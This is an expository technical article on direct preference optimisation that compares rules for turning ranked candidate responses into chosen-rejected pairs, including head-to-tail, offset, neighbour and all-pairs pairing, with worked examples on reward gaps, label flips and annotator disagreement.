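# Turning ranked responses into preference pairs: head-to-tail pairing and top-versus-bottom selection

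## How ranked responses become training pairs for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model to favour the responses that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer. Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model on human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips both stages and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It usually comes late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). Lambert's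 *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

In its simplest form, direct preference optimisation needs two responses per prompt, which form a single pair. Developers now often sample many more than two, so they have to choose which responses to pair.

### From one prompt to a set of pairs

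Given a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax rule, a model writes N responses, called the candidate set. The responses differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

A scorer then grades or orders the candidates. It can be a reward model, an automatic metric, a second language model acting as judge, or a group of people. Sorting by score gives a ranking from 1, the best, to N, the worst. The developer uses this ranking to form pairs, each with a chosen (preferred) response and a rejected one. Standard DPO trains on these pairs and does not use the scores.

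In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) examine the conventional way of building preference pairs. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8, and scored the responses with a reward model called ArmoRM. Under the conventional rule, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one, so each prompt yields one pair however many responses are sampled.

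Other developers make several pairs from each prompt. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 film-review openings, ranked them with a sentiment classifier, and used all six possible pairs per opening, 150,000 in total. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project to train research agents, sampled several attempts at each task and paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task. After removing pairs whose chosen attempt did not score strictly higher than the rejected one, the project had about 21,000.

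### The Bradley-Terry model

DPO needs a way to connect "A is better than B" with numbers that training can adjust. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that has the same form as the Elo ratings in chess. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

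Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Under the model, judges therefore disagree often about responses of similar quality and rarely about responses that differ greatly in quality.

Only differences between rewards count in the Bradley-Terry model, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Scores from a reward model trained only on Bradley-Terry comparisons therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but a 6 on one prompt and a 4 on another do not show that the first response is better.

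The standard model also assumes that judgements are equally noisy on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) relaxes this assumption by dividing the reward difference by a noise scale that varies with the prompt, whereas ordinary DPO sets the scale to one for every prompt. The same reward difference therefore gives a preference probability closer to 0.5 on a noisy prompt.

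### The DPO loss

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn high reward without moving too far from the starting model. Formally, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model. This problem has an exact solution:

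π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π_ref(y | x) the probability that the reference model gives to that response, and π* the best model. The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so they sum to one. Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible response.

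Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward through the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains uses only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and π for the model in training, the loss for one pair is:

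L = −log σ(m), where m = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The implicit margin, m, is β times how much larger the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is under the trained model than under the reference model. Training lowers the average of L over all pairs, which raises the margins.

The coefficient β comes from the penalty on drifting away from the reference model. A larger β makes this penalty heavier and, in the loss, makes a given change in probabilities produce a larger margin. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for a summarisation task.

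Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115 (values this low are normal because log-probabilities are summed over all tokens). After some training, the model being trained gives them −118 and −121. The chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one's has fallen by 6, a difference of 8, so with β = 0.1 the implicit margin is 0.8. The loss is −log σ(0.8), or about 0.37, down from 0.69 before training.

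### The gradient and the equal starting weights

The gradient shows what a pair does to the model during a training step:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, which sets the strength of both changes. It approaches 1 when the model, compared with the reference, has shifted strongly towards the rejected response, and it approaches 0 when the margin is already large. In the invented case it is σ(−0.8), about 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight important because a naive version of the method without it can make a model degenerate into meaningless text.

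At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms in m are zero. Every implicit margin is therefore zero, and every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 1/2. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the initial gradient as −β/2 times the average of the bracket over the data. This expression does not include the reward gap, which is the difference between the scorer's grades for the two responses.

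Weights can stay close to 1/2 for some time. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) logged the product σ(m)σ(−m), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin m is zero. The product averaged 0.24993 over the first 83 steps of a DPO run, corresponding to a weight within about 0.01 of 1/2, and 0.237 over the remaining steps, corresponding to a weight of roughly 0.39.

The weights spread out as training goes on, but not according to the scorer's grades. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) distinguishes the explicit reward margin, which comes from a reward model, from the implicit one, which comes from the model in training. Only the implicit margin enters the DPO weight. A pair with a huge reward gap can keep a small implicit margin if the two responses are hard for the model to tell apart, and a pair with almost no gap can acquire a large one if some surface feature separates them. Lambert's statement that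 DPO treats every preference pair with equal weight is therefore compatible with the per-example weight that Rafailov and colleagues describe. Lambert means that the strength of the preference plays no part, while the per-example weight depends on how far the model has already separated the pair.

Even when pairs have equal weights, some move the model further than others from the start, because the bracketed term in the gradient varies with the length and wording of the responses. The size of this effect is not tied to how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one.

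### Why the choice of pairs matters

If four candidate responses score 9.0, 6.1, 6.0 and 2.0, pairing the first with the last gives a reward gap of 7, and pairing the middle two gives a gap of 0.1. If these scores were Bradley-Terry rewards, judges would prefer the higher-scored response more than 99.9% of the time in the first pair and about 52.5% of the time in the second. Standard DPO starts both pairs at the same weight of 1/2.

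With many independent human judgements, the split in votes would reflect the strength of a preference. If a thousand people compared the two middle responses and followed the Bradley-Terry model, about 525 would pick one and 475 the other. Because these labels conflict, the loss on that pair would be lowest at an implicit margin of about 0.1, which is the true gap. Sorting by score removes the conflicting labels, since the response with 6.1 wins every time. When a pair always has the same winner, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a near-tie has the same target as a pair with a large gap in score.

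Khorasani and colleagues write that the DPO objective "uses the preference direction but not its strength." Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, had already changed the loss so that stronger preferences require larger margins. Under the standard loss, a developer controls what the model learns from a ranking mainly by choosing which pairs to include and how many.

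Adding or dropping pairs can change the result of DPO even when every label is correct, because real models share parameters across responses and cannot fit every comparison at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which the outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The selection should matter little if the data are unlimited, the model can represent any assignment of probabilities, and the comparisons link all the responses, since any set of correct comparisons then describes the same underlying rewards.

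Direct preference optimisation can also train on whole rankings, without splitting them into pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived a loss for this from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats ranking as choosing the best of all N candidates, then the best of those left, and so on. With two candidates, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert reports that practitioners use the ranking loss far less than the pairwise loss.

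### On-policy and off-policy responses

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects the actions, which here is the language model being trained. Candidate responses sampled from that model are on-policy, and responses from any other source are off-policy. The same responses can therefore be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, responses from aya-3B are on-policy data for training aya-3B and off-policy data for training EuroLLM-9B.

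Papers define "on-policy" differently. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses "on-policy sampling" only for methods that draw new responses from the current model during training. Ordinary DPO is offline by that definition, because its dataset stays fixed. Xiao and colleagues apply the term to responses that the model wrote just before DPO training began, and discussions of pairing usually use this looser sense. As training changes the model, these responses gradually become less typical of what it would write.

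Iterative DPO reduces the problem by sampling a new batch from the updated model after each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that such methods are only partly online, since the data arrive in batches. Even with fresh sampling, training can use only what the model produces, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes, so if all N candidates are poor, the best of them is still poor.

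Off-policy data are still common, often because they already exist. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown model. To reduce the mismatch, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference model.

Some developers label a response as chosen or rejected according to which model wrote it. According to Lambert, the teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Cai and colleagues paired verified programs from GPT-4o with other models' programs that had failed at least one test. Neither approach requires a ranking. The pairing problem arises when a developer has several scored candidates for the same prompt, whether they came from one model or, as with Tülu 3, from a pool that included the model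 in training.

A developer has to decide how much of the ranking to use. Top-versus-bottom selection uses only the responses at the two extremes. Head-to-tail pairing matches the best response with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on inwards, until the last pair consists of two neighbours in the ranking. The order of those two may be little better than a guess, but DPO initially gives them the same weight as the first pair.

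## The pairing rules and how much of the candidate set each one uses

A pairing rule turns a ranked candidate set into pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) proves that two scorers can pick the same top k responses and still produce different training pairs, because the rule may also use lower-ranked responses. A scorer that is good at finding the best of N responses may therefore be a poor choice for building DPO pairs.

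### Rules that use part of the ranking

The simplest rule pairs rank 1, the best response, with rank N, the worst, and discards the rest. A broader rule takes the top k responses as chosen and the bottom k as rejected. Matching the two groups one to one gives k pairs, while pairing every chosen response with every rejected one, as *OffSeeker* did, gives k². With eight responses and k = 2, ranks 1 and 2 are paired with ranks 7 and 8, which gives two pairs under one-to-one matching and four under the full combination.

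Some developers form the two groups by score instead of by rank. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), which predicts what will persuade a particular person, samples 16 candidates per post. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the predictor, candidates scoring at least 0.65 go into a positive pool and those scoring at most 0.55 go into a negative pool. Each pair combines one candidate from each pool and must have a reward gap of at least 0.10, with at most eight pairs per post. The number of pairs therefore varies between prompts, and a prompt whose candidates all land in one pool yields none.

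Another option is to take the rank 1 response as chosen and draw the rejected response at random from the other N−1. The scorer then only has to find the best response. In *Bridging Data, Reasoning, and Alignment* (2026), a speech-generation project, a judge model compares the best response so far with one new candidate at a time until it has covered them all. This takes N−1 comparisons and leaves the other responses unranked. The project pairs the best response with one of the others, and rotates which one it uses each training epoch (a full pass through the data).

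### Rules that use the whole candidate set

Head-to-tail pairing of N ranked responses matches rank i with rank N+1−i. For eight responses, the pairs are 1–8, 2–7, 3–6 and 4–5. Pairing the top k responses with the bottom k gives the same pairs when k is N/2 and the best is matched with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.

Offset pairing splits a ranking of N responses in half and matches the halves in order, so rank i is paired with rank i+N/2. With eight responses, the pairs are 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 4–8, each four ranks apart.

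Neighbour pairing pairs adjacent responses in the ranking (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8). It resembles the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar scores. Recent language-model research also uses Swiss-style tournaments. *SABER-Math* (2026) had a model judge 150 documents over several rounds and, after the first round, paired documents with similar numbers of wins. *Reconstruction* (2026) ranks competing research hypotheses similarly. Close matches are useful in a tournament because their results refine the ranking, but in DPO the ranking already exists, and pairing neighbours would fill the training set with closely ranked pairs.

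The best-with-every-other rule pairs the top-ranked response with each of the remaining N−1 responses. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this rule to reasoning strategies. For each problem, the highest-scoring strategy is the chosen one in every pair, and each strategy with a strictly lower score is rejected once. All-pairs construction also pairs the other responses with each other. Only 2/N of all pairs include the best response (7 of 28 when N is 8), so most of an all-pairs dataset compares lower-ranked responses.

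The table gives the counts for even N. Its figures for N = 8 use k = 2 where a rule needs a k.

| Rule | Pairs | Pairs, N = 8 | Data utilisation | Utilisation, N = 8 | Smallest rank distance | Distance, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 1 | 1 | 2/N | 25% | N−1 | 7 |
| Top k with bottom k, one to one, inwards | k | 2 | 2k/N | 50% | N+1−2k | 5 |
| Top k with bottom k, all combinations | k² | 4 | 2k/N | 50% | N+1−2k | 5 |
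| Best with a random other | 1 | 1 | 2/N | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Head-to-tail | N/2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Offset | N/2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | N/2 | 4 |
| Neighbours in rank | N/2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Best with every other | N−1 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| All pairs | N(N−1)/2 | 28 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Sampling and scoring eight responses takes the same compute under any pairing rule, but the DPO stage has 28 times as many pairs to process under all-pairs construction as under best-with-worst pairing. All-pairs construction also puts each of the N responses in N−1 pairs, often as the chosen response in some and the rejected one in others. For example, the response ranked 4th of 8 is chosen in four pairs and rejected in three.

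A rule can have full data utilisation, meaning it uses every response, and still leave out most of the possible comparisons. Head-to-tail pairing covers only one in every N−1 possible pairs, or 4 of 28 for eight responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats the candidate set as a complete graph, with responses as points and possible comparisons as lines between them. For eight responses, head-to-tail pairing keeps four lines that share no points. The training data then include rank 1 beating rank 8 and rank 2 beating rank 7, but no chain of comparisons connects rank 1 with rank 2. Connecting all N responses takes at least N−1 pairs. Pairing the best response with every other response uses exactly that number, as does an overlapping version of neighbour pairing (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and so on).

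Two rules with identical counts can still give DPO very different data. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* shows that the average gradients of two equal-sized pair sets differ by at most 2G(1 − overlap). Here G is an upper limit on the gradient of any single pair, and the overlap is the share of pairs the two sets have in common. Head-to-tail and offset pairing share no pairs when N is 8, so the overlap is zero and the bound reaches its maximum, 2G. The actual difference may be much smaller.

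### Odd numbers of candidates and tied scores

When N is odd, head-to-tail pairing would match the middle response with itself, so the developer has to drop it. Seven responses give 1–7, 2–6 and 3–5, and data utilisation falls to 6/7, or about 86%. The innermost pair is then two ranks apart instead of one. Offset pairing can drop the middle response too, which gives 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. Neighbour pairing also leaves one response over. In *Reconstruction*'s tournaments, a leftover candidate gets a free point in the first round, but standard DPO can't train on a response without a partner. The other rules work the same way for odd and even N.

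A candidate set can have an odd number of responses when the number of samples varies by prompt. *BEACON* (2025) describes an algorithm that starts with three responses per prompt and draws up to 16. Pairing the best response with the worst would give one pair per prompt however many responses there were. Head-to-tail pairing would give eight pairs for 16 responses and one for three, so prompts with more samples would count for more in training.

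Ties are a bigger problem because standard DPO needs a winner and a loser. Developers usually discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with either of two older extensions that also assign a probability to ties. In translation and summarisation experiments, training on tied pairs reduced the performance of ordinary DPO but not of these variants.

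Coarse scales make ties likely. The judge model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, grades helpfulness in whole numbers from 1 to 10. When the best response is paired with the worst, a tie for first or last place only requires choosing one of the tied responses, which the pipeline in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) does at random. If every response has the same score, no pair can be made, and *BEACON* excludes such prompts.

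Head-to-tail pairing is more affected by ties, since the innermost pair has no winner if the two middle responses score the same. A pass-or-fail scorer is the extreme case. If five of eight programs pass their tests and three fail, the passes take ranks 1 to 5. Head-to-tail pairing then gives three usable pairs and one tied pair of passes. Offset pairing also gives three usable pairs, and all-pairs construction gives 5 × 3 = 15.

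A scorer may also use several metrics that disagree. *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ranks ten speech samples on each of three metrics, converts the ranks to points from 0 to 9 and adds them up. *MimicLM* (2026), which presents a voice-imitation model, instead checks all pairs among eight candidates and requires the chosen one to be at least as good on all three metrics and strictly better on at least one. Some pairs have no winner under this test, so it may not produce the complete ranking that head-to-tail pairing needs.

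### Reward gaps in a worked example

Suppose a reward model gives eight responses the scores 1.42, 0.85, 0.47, 0.15, −0.15, −0.47, −0.85 and −1.42. These are about the average values from drawing eight numbers from a standard normal distribution and sorting them. The scores are closer together in the middle than at the ends.

| Rule | Reward gaps | Total | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
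| Top 2 with bottom 2, one to one, inwards | 2.84, 1.70 | 4.54 | 1.70 |
| Head-to-tail | 2.84, 1.70, 0.94, 0.30 | 5.78 | 0.30 |
| Offset | 1.57, 1.32, 1.32, 1.57 | 5.78 | 1.32 |
| Neighbours in rank | 0.57, 0.32, 0.32, 0.57 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Best with every other | 0.57, 0.95, 1.27, 1.57, 1.89, 2.27, 2.84 | 11.36 | 0.57 |
| All pairs | 28 gaps from 0.30 to 2.84 | 31.50 | 0.30 |

Head-to-tail pairing includes both the widest gap in the candidate set and the narrowest, 0.30, which is about a tenth as large. Whether a gap that small reflects a real difference in quality depends on the size of the scorer's errors. Offset pairing puts every pair four ranks apart, and its gaps all lie between 1.32 and 1.57. They vary because the scores are unevenly spaced.

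The average gap is 1.445 under both rules. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.95 for head-to-tail pairing and 0.125 for offset pairing.

### Why the totals are equal and the spreads are not

Head-to-tail and offset pairing have the same total gap for any set of scores. Both take every chosen response from the upper half of the ranking and every rejected response from the lower half, and both use each response once. Adding up the gaps therefore means adding all the scores in the upper half and subtracting all those in the lower half:

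total gap = (s₁ + … + s_{N/2}) − (s_{N/2+1} + … + s_N)

Here sᵢ is the score at rank i. In the example, the upper half sums to 2.89 and the lower half to −2.89, so the total is 5.78. Eight responses allow 24 ways to match the two halves one to one, and all of them have this total.

No other way of dividing the eight responses into four pairs gives a larger total. Each pair contributes its higher score minus its lower one, so four scores are subtracted, and the total is largest when those are the lowest four. Neighbour pairing reaches only 1.78 because it subtracts some high scores, such as 0.85, and adds some low ones, such as −0.85.

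The matching does affect how the total divides among the pairs. Take two responses from the upper half with scores a and b, where a is at least b, and two from the lower half with scores c and d, where c is at least d. Matching them inwards gives the gaps a − d and b − c. Matching them in order gives a − c and b − d. The sum is the same, but a − d is the largest of these four gaps and b − c is the smallest. Comparing the squares of the gaps shows how much more unequal the inward version is:

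(a − d)² + (b − c)² − (a − c)² − (b − d)² = 2(a − b)(c − d) ≥ 0

Any matching of the two halves other than head-to-tail contains at least two pairs that follow the in-order pattern. Swapping their partners makes the gaps more unequal, or leaves them unchanged if scores tie. Repeating such swaps produces head-to-tail pairing, so this pairing has the widest spread of all 24 matchings. Swaps in the opposite direction lead to offset pairing, which has the narrowest spread and the largest minimum gap.

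The same pattern holds for the four scores in the earlier example, 9.0, 6.1, 6.0 and 2.0. Head-to-tail pairing gives gaps of 7.0 and 0.1, and offset pairing gives gaps of 3.0 and 4.1. Both total 7.1, so a developer cannot tell the two rules apart from a dataset's average reward gap alone.

For any even N, the centre pair consists of ranks N/2 and N/2+1, and sampling more responses tends to bring their scores closer together. With draws from the same normal distribution, the expected gap between these two scores is about 0.30 for eight responses and 0.04 for 64.

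### Which rules developers use

Many developers still pair the best response with the worst, the convention that Xiao and colleagues described. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* samples four responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For helpfulness data, it keeps a pair only if the best response scores above 6 out of 10 and the gap is at least 2 points. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, which is about rewording how people explain events, uses the same pairing rule with a minimum gap of 0.5 and a filter for near-duplicates.

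The rule is also common in speech and music generation:

- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPDPO*, trained a speech model to stress particular words. They generated five candidates per input, scored how clearly each one stressed the marked words and no others, and paired the highest score with the lowest. After filters for audio quality and a minimum level of emphasis, they had 5,171 pairs.
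- NVIDIA's *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization*, a guide to training a text-to-speech model, pairs the best and worst of six samples. It drops the pair if even the chosen sample has a character error rate above 0.01.
- Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, had music experts rank four candidates at a time and kept the pair with the largest preference gap. Measured by rank, this is the first and the last. About 500 prompts in four versions each gave roughly 2,000 pairs.

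These candidate sets are small, so pairing the best response with the worst leaves out a smaller share of the responses than it would with a set of eight. Before filtering, data utilisation is 50% for LLM-jp-4 and StepAudio 3 Music, 40% for EMPDPO and 33% for Magpie-TTS. It would be about 6% with 32 responses.

In *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 candidates and scored them with an automatic predictor of listeners' ratings. They put the top four in the chosen set and the bottom four in the rejected set, which gives four pairs and uses 25% of the candidates. Tian and colleagues, in their earlier speech study, took the top and bottom 20% of ten samples, or two from each end.

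All-pairs construction is often a first step before filtering. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned documents. For each of 23,726 documents, they collected outputs from four models and added the reference transcription, which made five candidates and ten possible pairs. They then used a multi-stage filter, guided by a judge model's scores and written justifications, to reduce the 237,260 pairs to 49,170. That is about two pairs per document, as head-to-tail pairing would have given, but the filter could keep any pairs that met its criteria instead of having them fixed by rank.

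Han and colleagues report that when people supply preferences pair by pair, developers commonly generate a few responses per prompt and ask annotators to label either one pair or every pair. Han and colleagues propose generating a larger pool and choosing the most informative pairs for labelling. The responses have no ranking at that stage, so a developer would need a provisional scorer before applying head-to-tail pairing or any other rank-based rule.

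No published DPO recipe appears to use head-to-tail pairing across a full ranking, under that name or any other. Mathematicians call this kind of matching counter-monotonic. *Deliberation via Matching* (2025), a voting theory paper unrelated to model training, uses it in one of its proofs. The proof takes two groups of voters who disagree about a pair of candidates and matches the highest value in one group with the lowest in the other, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. This rearrangement gives the matching a regular structure without reducing the number of pairs that favour a given candidate.

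The most similar rule in DPO practice pairs the top k responses with the bottom k. Li and colleagues do not specify how they match their four chosen responses with the rejected ones. If they matched the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, their pairs would be the first four of the 16 that head-to-tail pairing makes from 32 responses, and the two responses in each pair would be at least 25 ranks apart.

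## Noise in pairs of similar quality

When the two responses in a DPO pair are of similar quality, the label is doubtful for two reasons. The scorer may have ranked them in the wrong order, or the order may be right, in that most people agree with it, but a large minority would still pick the other response.

### Scorer error

A scorer's grade is the true reward of a response plus some error. Suppose the errors in the eight-score example are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scorer will then put two responses in the wrong order about three times in 100,000 if their true rewards differ by 2.84, 0.8% of the time if they differ by 1.70, 9% if they differ by 0.94, and 34% if they differ by 0.30. A better scorer, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would misorder responses that differ by 0.30 only 1.7% of the time, so the reliability of a pair depends on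 the scorer's error as well as the gap in reward.

People also score inconsistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and ten of them judged again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the original answer was only "slightly better", the figure was 58.6% (17 of 29), which can't be distinguished from chance in so small a sample. The paper tested its models only on the "much better" comparisons.

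Pairs with a wide score gap are less prone to noise, but not free of it. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) took the pairs with the largest gap under one reward model and rescored them with another that performs about as well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Some of the pairs were ambiguous under the second model. Selection is probably part of the reason. The top score out of eight is more likely than the others to contain an error in the response's favour, and the bottom score an error against it, so the widest observed gap tends to overstate the true one.

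### Disagreement among people

Even with a perfect scorer, it can be unclear which response is better, because annotators disagree for reasons that more care would not remove. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements between annotators by cause. Sometimes the prompt is underspecified and each response answers a valid reading of it. Annotators also differ over format (paragraphs, lists or headings), how much expertise a response should assume, and refusals.

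In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), agreement between annotators depended on the gap in quality. They compared writing by leading models, which was mostly of similar quality, and any two annotators agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On three pairs with a clear difference, the same annotators agreed 7–0. The paper attributes the disagreement to readers weighting qualities differently, since each reader's overall choices fitted their own ratings on particular dimensions.

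*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern for long research answers. Human annotators agreed substantially more with each other and with automatic evaluators when judging three systems of clearly different quality than when judging six that included several of similar quality.

A smaller effect appears in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset whose annotators also report how strongly they prefer a response. Khorasani and colleagues withheld one annotator's judgement and checked whether it agreed with the others. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher when the others had reported stronger preferences, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 4.3 points. Strength labels therefore carry some information about reliability, though the audit does not show that they work as calibrated probabilities. The test required withholding a judgement because the final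 labels agreed 100% of the time, at every strength, with the annotations used to produce them.

The two sources of noise need different treatment. Averaging several independent scores brings the score closer to the true reward, which reduces label flips. Collecting more votes on two nearly equal responses only measures more precisely how evenly people split.

### Disagreement rates in the eight-score example

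If the eight scores are true rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, every label is correct, but a judge will still disagree with a label with probability σ(−gap). The head-to-tail pairs have gaps of 2.84, 1.70, 0.94 and 0.30, so their probabilities are about 5%, 15%, 28% and 43%. For offset pairing, the probabilities are between 17% and 21%. The table gives the figures for each rule to one decimal place.

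| Rule | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Top 2 with bottom 2, one to one, inwards | 5.5% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Best with every other | 5.5% | 36.1% | 18.7% |
| Offset | 17.2% | 21.1% | 19.2% |
| Head-to-tail | 5.5% | 42.6% | 22.9% |
| All pairs | 5.5% | 42.6% | 26.4% |
| Neighbours in rank | 36.1% | 42.1% | 39.1% |

Head-to-tail and offset pairing use the same eight responses and have the same average gap, 1.445, but judges disagree with 23% of head-to-tail labels and 19% of offset labels. The rates differ because the logistic function σ is concave for positive gaps, rising steeply at first and then flattening towards 1. Its second derivative, σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), is negative whenever σ is above one half.

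A pair with the average gap would have a disagreement rate of 19.1%. Widening the gap to 2.84, as in the outermost head-to-tail pair, lowers the rate by 13.6 points. Narrowing it to 0.30 raises the rate by 23.5 points, even though the gap changes by less. If two gaps have a fixed sum, making them more unequal raises their combined disagreement rate. Any other one-to-one matching of the upper and lower halves can be turned into head-to-tail pairing by swapping partners, with each swap making two gaps more unequal without changing their sum. Head-to-tail pairing therefore has the highest expected disagreement of all 24 matchings, and offset pairing has the lowest. This holds for any set of scores.

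The size of the difference depends on how sharply judges distinguish between responses. If every score were three times as large, the average rates would be 8.8% for head-to-tail pairing and 1.4% for offset pairing. If every score were a third as large, both would be about 38%, because judges could hardly tell any of the responses apart.

Most of the excess comes from the innermost pair. Without it, the average for head-to-tail pairing falls to 16.4%, below the average for offset pairing, though the training data then include only six of the eight responses.

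### Which ranking errors cause label flips

An imperfect scorer mislabels a pair only when it ranks the pair's two responses in the wrong order, so many ranking mistakes leave the labels correct. Suppose the scorer swaps the two best of eight responses. Head-to-tail pairing then matches the true best with the seventh and the true second with the eighth, instead of the other way round, and both labels are still correct. Similarly, any error within the upper half or within the lower half changes only which responses are paired.

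An error across the middle of the ranking is more serious for head-to-tail pairing than for offset pairing. If the scorer swaps the fourth and fifth of eight responses, head-to-tail pairing puts those two together and labels them the wrong way round. Offset pairing matches the true fourth response with the first and the true fifth with the eighth, and both labels are correct because the responses in each pair are three ranks apart. Swapping neighbours is the easiest mistake for a scorer to make, and scores are usually closest together in the middle of the ranking.

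Offset pairing cannot help if most of the candidates are equally good. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. One image is clearly best, and the others differ by amounts that may be noise. Head-to-tail pairing gives gaps of 0.85 and 0.03, and offset pairing gives 0.83 and 0.05. Any rule that splits these images into two pairs must pair two of the three poor ones with each other.

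### How flipped labels shrink the learned parameters

Label flips waste training examples, and Deng and colleagues argue that they also shrink what the model learns from the correct labels. Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and that training has to recover the weights. In DPO, this reward is the implicit reward (β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's).

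Let d be the true reward difference between the better and worse response, and let ζ be an error that varies from one comparison to the next. The better response then wins with probability σ(d + ζ) instead of σ(d). Because σ is concave for positive values, errors that cancel out on average still lower the average probability that the better response wins. For example, suppose d = 1 and ζ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The better response wins with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, for an average of 0.69, compared with 0.73 without errors. If training doesn't account for ζ, it fits a reward difference of 0.80, which is a fifth less than the true value.

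When this noise affects every comparison, it pulls the fitted weights towards zero. If the errors are far larger than any real difference in quality, the labels are essentially random and weights of zero fit them well. In DPO, smaller weights mean smaller implicit margins and a model that stays closer to the reference model.

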